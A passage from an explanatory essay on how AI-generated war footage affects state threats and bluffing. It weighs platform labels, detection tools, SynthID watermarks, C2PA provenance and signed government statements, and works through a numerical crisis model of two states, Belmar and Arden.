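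Generated pictures could also tempt a state to bluff by showing missiles or warships it doesn't have. This shouldn't work for long against a rival with radar. Post and Sechser found that ships persuade largely because they change who would win, which a picture of a ship can't do. The lasting effect may be on honest states. If nobody trusts footage of a missile test, a government with a real new missile has to fire it where its rival's sensors can detect it, as Russia did with the Oreshnik, and that is more alarming than releasing a video. This is still a guess, since no government is known to have carried out a test because people doubted its videos.

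### What authentication can prove

Platform labels are the weakest measure. In early March 2026 X said it would suspend users from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-made war footage without disclosing it, and permanently if they did it again. This may discourage people who post for money. It won't deter the Tehran Times or an embassy, which don't need the income, and X's rules don't apply to a president posting on Truth Social.

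Detection software makes mistakes. DW ran a fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar through a tool that gave a confidence score of 73 percent that AI had made it, and DW warned that such tools are known to flag genuine pictures too. Watermarks are more reliable when present. SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's AI adds to its pictures, revealed the use of that AI in both the Bahrain base picture and an Iranian embassy's video about Trump and Jeffrey Epstein. But a picture without the mark may have come from another company's AI software.

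*Provenance* records help people confirm that media is real. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and software companies support, a device attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. The record helps only if someone checks it, and a screenshot does not preserve it.

Governments could sign their statements in a similar way. Belmar's foreign ministry would keep a secret number, called a private key, and publish a matching public key. Software would use the private key and the text of each statement to produce a signature. Anyone could then use the public key to confirm that the ministry had signed exactly that text, and the check would fail if one word had changed. Most readers now rely on the platform's account system, but X sells its blue badge. EBU Spotlight's check of the Iranian embassies worked only because Iran's foreign ministry had published a list.

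Signatures could help Arden considerably by separating Belmar's threats from forged ones. In the earlier example with 100 crises, a resolved Belmar makes 18 threats and an unresolved one makes 24, so after a threat Arden puts the chance that Belmar would fight at 43 percent. Suppose a forger publishes a false threat in half of the 58 crises in which Belmar says nothing. Arden then hears 71 threats, and Belmar would fight in only 19 of those crises, or 27 percent.

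| How often an unresolved Belmar threatens | Chance of a fight after a signed threat | After an unsigned threat, with the forger at work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 27% |
| 80% | 22% | 21% |

If Arden would lose 80 in a war, it lands when it thinks the chance of a fight is below 33 percent. In the top row, signatures therefore keep it at home when Belmar makes a real threat, and the risk of war falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. In the bottom row, signatures are almost useless because nearly four in five of Belmar's threats are bluffs, and a signature shows only that Belmar sent the threat. Real rivals would do better than this Arden even without signatures, because they can ask each other whether a message is authentic.

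Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) confirmed that the Kharg post, which ended with "President DJT," came from Trump's own account. The fact-checkers could also show that the explosions were artificial. But Iran could not learn from either finding whether Trump was thinking of bombing the island. A digital signature would not have helped, just as it would not have helped anyone interpret the string of letters that a small child posted from US Strategic Command's real account in 2021.

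Signing can still make a threat a little more binding, because a leader who has signed it can't tell voters that someone forged it. That removes the excuse that raised the risk of war from 10 to 15 percent. A government that means to bluff has reason to leave its threats unsigned, and if other governments routinely signed theirs, a rival might learn something from the missing signature. But a confident bluffer would sign too, since signing is easy and hurts the bluffer only if someone calls the bluff.
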